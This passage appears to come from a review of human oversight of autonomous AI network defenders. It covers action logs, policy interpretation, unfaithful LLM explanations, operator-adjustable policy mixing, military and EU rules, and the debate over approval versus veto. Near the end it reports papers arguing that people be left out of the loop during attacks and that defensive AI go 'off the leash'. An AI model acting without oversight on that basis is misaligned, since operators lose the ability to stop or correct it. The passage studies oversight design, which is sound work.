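One of Kang and colleagues' scenarios shows how such a log can be used. Staff are renaming many files on an important server as part of an approved migration. The defender misclassifies this as ransomware and isolates the server. The log shows that a person could have overridden the isolation in time and that rollback worked. The main fault was that nobody had given the defender the migration schedule, which retraining the policy would not have fixed.

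For learned policies, a record of individual actions may not reveal the overall strategy. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analysed two CAGE 2 defenders by simplifying the network's states and tracking important events. The defenders usually removed an intruder within one or two steps of a break-in, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. But some important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time. An ineffective action is not always a mistake, but reviewers can use a high rate of them to decide which behaviour to examine.

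Language-model defenders can write out their reasons in readable text. *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026) describes one that logs its reasoning and how it took account of a security expert's instructions, which changed its decisions. However, the reasons a model writes may not be what determined its choice. A reviewer can test them by removing the alert that the model cited and checking whether it still makes the same decision.

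Even a good explanation may not lead to good supervision. Aref and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice without making the joint decisions more accurate. In another study they cite, showing the system's confidence helped when it matched the system's accuracy and did harm otherwise. Zhang and colleagues show the reviewer how strongly their defender's two policies disagree, which could direct attention to doubtful cases. This measure of disagreement also needs to be checked against the defender's accuracy, because two policies can agree and both be wrong.

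### Changing priorities without retraining

A review may find that the defender did what its reward encouraged but not what the organisation wanted. Retraining takes time, so Mujtaba and colleagues tested a setting that operators could adjust while the defender runs. It mixes the trained policy with a second policy that protects chosen servers:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a\mid o)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{protective}}(a\mid o)$$

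Here $o$ is the current observation, $a$ is an action, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the trained policy restores the database server with probability 10% and the protective policy does so with probability 70%, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives a probability of 40%.

In their modified CAGE 2 simulator, the trained policy alone never chose actions that served the new priority. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 it did so on about half of its steps, and with $\alpha$ at 1 on nearly all of them. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 worked about equally well on networks of 16 to 61 machines. As $\alpha$ increased, the score on the original reward fell slowly at first and then more steeply, so a moderate setting reduced that score relatively little.

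The automatic version that switches policies after an important server is hit always reacts at least one step late. A supervisor who learns of an attack on a similar company could raise $\alpha$ beforehand. The experiment had no human operators, so it does not show whether people would choose good settings under pressure.

### Laws and official guidance

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it neither requires human approval of a network defender's actions nor authorises the defender to act alone.

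CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that even for weapons, the earlier version of the directive never required a human in the loop, though people often assume it did. The 2023 version waives its special senior review for some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous to handle otherwise. This waiver is the nearest parallel to automated network defence, although it does not legally apply to network defence. The department's general AI principles, which the directive reprints, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate any AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

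The 2023 directive may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum covers national-security AI more widely and calls for systems that are "steerable and controllable". That phrase does not by itself require a supervisor to approve each action, because a supervisor with a working veto could satisfy it.

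American targeting doctrine has moved in a similar direction. Under a revision approved in April 2026, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns military targets and sets no rule for defending computer networks.

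The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed duties, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises: people must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or reverse it. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. A product that only defends networks would therefore normally fall outside it, while one that also controls water pressure, for example, might not. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

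The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

### How much authority people should keep

The strongest argument for requiring human approval of every consequential action is that some harm is irreversible and staff may know things the defender does not, such as that a nurse is using the computer it is about to isolate. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) argues that in hospitals a learned defender should assist operators, not replace them unconditionally, and proposes approval workflows as a future addition. Kang and colleagues require two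 people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between customers, but require no approval for quick, reversible actions.

The main objection to requiring approval is delay, since a fast intruder may finish before anyone answers. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. A mild temporary response, such as the traffic block in the domain-controller example, reduces the harm from waiting. Requiring approval is much harder to justify where no such measure exists.

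Supporters of a veto want to keep the defender's speed without giving up human judgement. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, proposes that the machine handle fast reactions while a human commander judges whether the mission is still meeting its goals. Lohn and colleagues recommend matching a defender's authority to how much trust it has earned and how risky its decisions are, as with the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* proposes making oversight of agents a separate function of a security team, so that it doesn't add to the work of already overloaded analysts.

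A veto cannot prevent damage that happens faster than a person can understand it, and a supervisor who often reverses correct responses makes the defence worse. Vetoes are most useful against errors that repeat or build up. For example, if a defender keeps wrongly isolating servers, a supervisor may not act in time to save the first one but can stop the defender from isolating many more.

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) argues for leaving the human out during an attack. It compares the supervisor to the owner of a self-driving car who has driven less since buying it. In an emergency, that owner is probably less alert and less capable than the car, so grabbing the wheel makes a collision more likely. The paper expects a network supervisor to do even worse, because almost nothing in the network environment was designed for people. Designers would still set the defender's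 goals and have it explain its actions to users. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, also urges companies to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can respond at machine speed.

This argument holds only if the defender is better than the person in that situation. That may be true of routine attacks, where even a supervisor with perfect information added little to KEEP or H-MARL Expert. Against the harsher attacker, the same supervisor cut KEEP's loss by more than half. That supervisor was a script with far more information than a human would have, so the comparison cannot establish that people should intervene. But it suggests that supervisors should watch for signs that the defender cannot handle an attack, such as repeated Restores of the same machine, instead of checking every action equally.
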